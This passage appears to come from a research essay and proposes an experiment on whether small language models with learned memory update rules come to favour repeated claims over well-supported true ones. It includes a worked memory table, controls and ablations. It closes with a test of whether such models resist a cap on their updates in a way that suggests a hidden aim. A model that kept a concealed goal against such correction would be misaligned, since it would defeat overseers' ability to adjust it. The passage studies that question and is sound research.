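The earlier example of a repeated rumor suggests a way to combine these methods. Researchers would write documents about invented towns, so that the slow weights can't already contain the answers. One document might claim that a bridge opened in 1911 and include an inspection record that lets a reader work out the date. In the main training set, each true claim would appear three times with a supporting record, and each false claim once without one. Researchers would ask for the date after several thousand tokens of other text, when the document is beyond the reach of attention. The gradient from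 the answer would pass back through the memory updates, as in Kim and Kothari's post-training.

Three groups of twenty small models would train on this set. Two groups would also train on extra documents in which false claims appear three times and true ones once, with a record. The first group would score by giving the true claim, and the second by giving the repeated one. The third group would see only the main set. The researchers would compare models that had the same loss on new documents of the main kind.

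We can use the one-number memory to work out what to expect. As before, 1 stands for the true claim and −1 for the false one. The repetition rule uses a step size of 0.05 for a new claim and 0.25 for a repeated one, while the truth rule uses 0.05 for an unsupported claim and 0.196 for a supported one.

| Document | Memory under the repetition rule | Memory under the truth rule |
|---|---|---|
| True claim three times, then false claim once | 0.60 | 0.60 |
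| False claim three times, then true claim once | −0.60 | 0.23 |
| True claim once, then false claim once | −0.01 | 0.25 |

The two rules have the same error on the main training set, shown in the first row, but different errors in the other rows. The third group would be the most informative because nothing in its training favors either rule. If nearly all twenty models behaved like the repetition group, the outer loop would be consistently biased toward the easier cue. If they split, which rule a model learned would depend on chance.

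The tests would need to reword the repetitions and vary the order of the claims, since a delta-rule memory favors the latest one. They would also need some forged records and new kinds of evidence, such as dates that have to be consistent with each other. Otherwise the "truth" rule might just be storing anything that comes with an inspection record. Even then, the experiment could rule out only the proxies that the researchers had thought of.

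A difference in answers might also come from how the model reads its memory. To check, the researchers could fix every gate at its average value while keeping the updates the same size. If the first two groups then gave the same answers, the gates had caused the difference. If their answers still differed, the cause would lie in the keys, the values or how the model reads its memory.

In a longer test, the researchers would follow each model through 50,000 tokens in which repeated claims gradually become less reliable, and question a disposable copy of it every 5,000 tokens. They could then cap the step size for repeated claims in the finished repetition models. If the rule is only a filter, these models should start losing the claims. If they kept the claims by forgetting more slowly, or by writing them into their own output, that would be evidence that the rule has an aim. No experiment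 on a learned update rule has yet produced evidence of this kind.
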